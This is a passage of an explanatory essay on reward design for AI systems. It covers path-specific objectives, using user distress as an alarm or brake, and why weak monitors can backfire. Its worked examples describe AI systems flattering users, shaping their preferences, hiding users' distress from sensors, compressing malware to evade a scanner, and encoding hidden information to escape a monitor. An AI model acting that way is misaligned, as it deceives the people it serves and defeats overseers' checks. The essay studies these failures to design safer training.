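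Much depends on where the approval comes from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested five ways of supplying approval in the same grid with the camera. Agents that used learned approval didn't optimize the task fully, and the paper leaves open whether longer training would improve their performance or bring reward hacking back. For systems that recommend content, it identifies the central difficulty as building approval that reflects real value to users rather than engagement, which is the problem socially grounded feedback was supposed to solve.

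### Scoring as if the person hadn't changed

A system could keep its long horizon if developers removed only the reward it gets from changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores an action by

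$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

where $a$ is the action under consideration, $\bar{a}$ is a default action, and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is how the person's preferences would have developed under the default. The system gets credit for everything the action achieves except through its effect on those preferences.

For the novelist, the default could be a chatbot that leaves her tastes alone, so that she goes on wanting candour. Ten days of candour would then score higher than ten days of praise, so a chatbot could no longer raise its score by making her want praise.

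The totals are the same as when every reply is judged by her initial preferences, but the two standards differ if her preferences would have changed anyway. Suppose a bad review makes her want encouragement from the sixth day, whatever the chatbot does. Under the path-specific objective, the best policy is then five days of candour followed by five of praise, which scores 75. A standard fixed on her first-day preferences would favour candour for all ten days. The path-specific objective therefore removes the reward for changing her preferences without holding her to the ones she started with.

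Removing the incentive to change a person doesn't stop the system from changing her by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add the condition that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you handle it carelessly. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that attachment is, since a friendlier manner was enough to increase people's sadness at parting. That effect wasn't the chatbot's goal, so removing an incentive wouldn't have prevented it.

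The score is also hard to calculate. It combines what the system does with the preferences the person would have had if the system had acted differently, and these can't both happen. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that even experiments can't generally measure this quantity beyond a single step. Developers need a causal model of how people's preferences change. If that model underestimates the effect of praise, some of the incentive to flatter will return.

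The drawback of this method is that it doesn't reward useful influence. A writing tutor would get no credit for teaching a student to welcome criticism, nor would a running coach for helping someone enjoy running. Developers could treat some preferences as open to influence and others as delicate, but they would then have to decide which changes are good for people, and the method was meant to avoid that decision.

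### Alarms and brakes

The simplest way to avoid rewarding manufactured reactions is to leave reactions out of training and use them only to alert people. Training then doesn't reward the model for producing smiles or suppressing complaints. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend more monitoring before any use of MONA.

Choosing between models by their alerts still creates some pressure to hide distress, but the pressure can be slight. If one candidate model in 100 happens to hide users' distress, a company that picks the one with the fewest alerts out of four will release such a model at most about 4% of the time. Training can create much more pressure, as in the example of the bad business plan. The pressure from choosing between models grows if a company compares hundreds of versions, or if engineers keep adjusting the model until the alerts stop.

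The drawback is that the model doesn't learn from the reactions. People have to find out what went wrong and fix it, which may take weeks and will miss complaints that nobody has time to investigate. Advocates of socially grounded feedback want a system that corrects itself sooner.

One compromise is to use people's reactions only as a brake, so that the system loses reward when they show distress but gains nothing when they show pleasure, much as Kingsford proposed. The system then has no reason to make calm people euphoric, with drugs or otherwise, although it might still avoid losing reward by sedating people who are distressed.

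But a penalty for upsetting people leaves most of the incentive to avoid unwelcome truths, even though it removes the incentive to delight people. Suppose candour about a bad business plan visibly upsets 30% of users, praise upsets 2%, and the reward drops by 1 point for each upset user. Praise then has an average advantage of 0.28, almost the same as the 0.3 in the earlier example. With the same starting model and KL penalty, training would raise the rate of praise from 20% to about 80%.

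It can also reward hiding distress. Imagine that removing the cause of someone's distress costs the system 3 points of its other reward, while keeping the distress from being recorded costs 1. If the penalty is $\lambda$ and an independent check discovers hidden distress with probability $q$, hiding it pays when

$$1 + \lambda q < 3$$

Hiding distress increases the system's expected reward if the chance of discovery is below 40% with a penalty of 5, or below 10% with a penalty of 20. A heavy penalty therefore works well when people have other ways to report harm, such as a complaints line outside the system's control, but no penalty is large enough if nobody ever discovers the hidden distress.

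Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software. A scanner detects the software, but if developers penalize the agent for being detected, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner no longer recognizes it.

Their loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone of its summaries, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The penalty therefore can't have been the main cause. The experiment by Baker and colleagues on models' written reasoning supports the warning better.

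To avoid the problem, developers might have distress stop the system without adding a penalty, but the stop can still act as one. If a conversation would have earned 10 points but stops early and earns 0, the effect on training is the same as a 10-point penalty. Removing interrupted conversations from the training data doesn't fully solve this either. The remaining conversations include those in which the system upset someone and the sensor didn't detect it, and training would reinforce whatever the system did in them.

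Another option is to give an interrupted conversation the reward it would probably have earned if it had continued. The stop then doesn't lower the system's reward, so training gives it no incentive to hide distress, but also no incentive to avoid causing it. Protection depends entirely on the sensor and on the people who decide what to do after the system stops.
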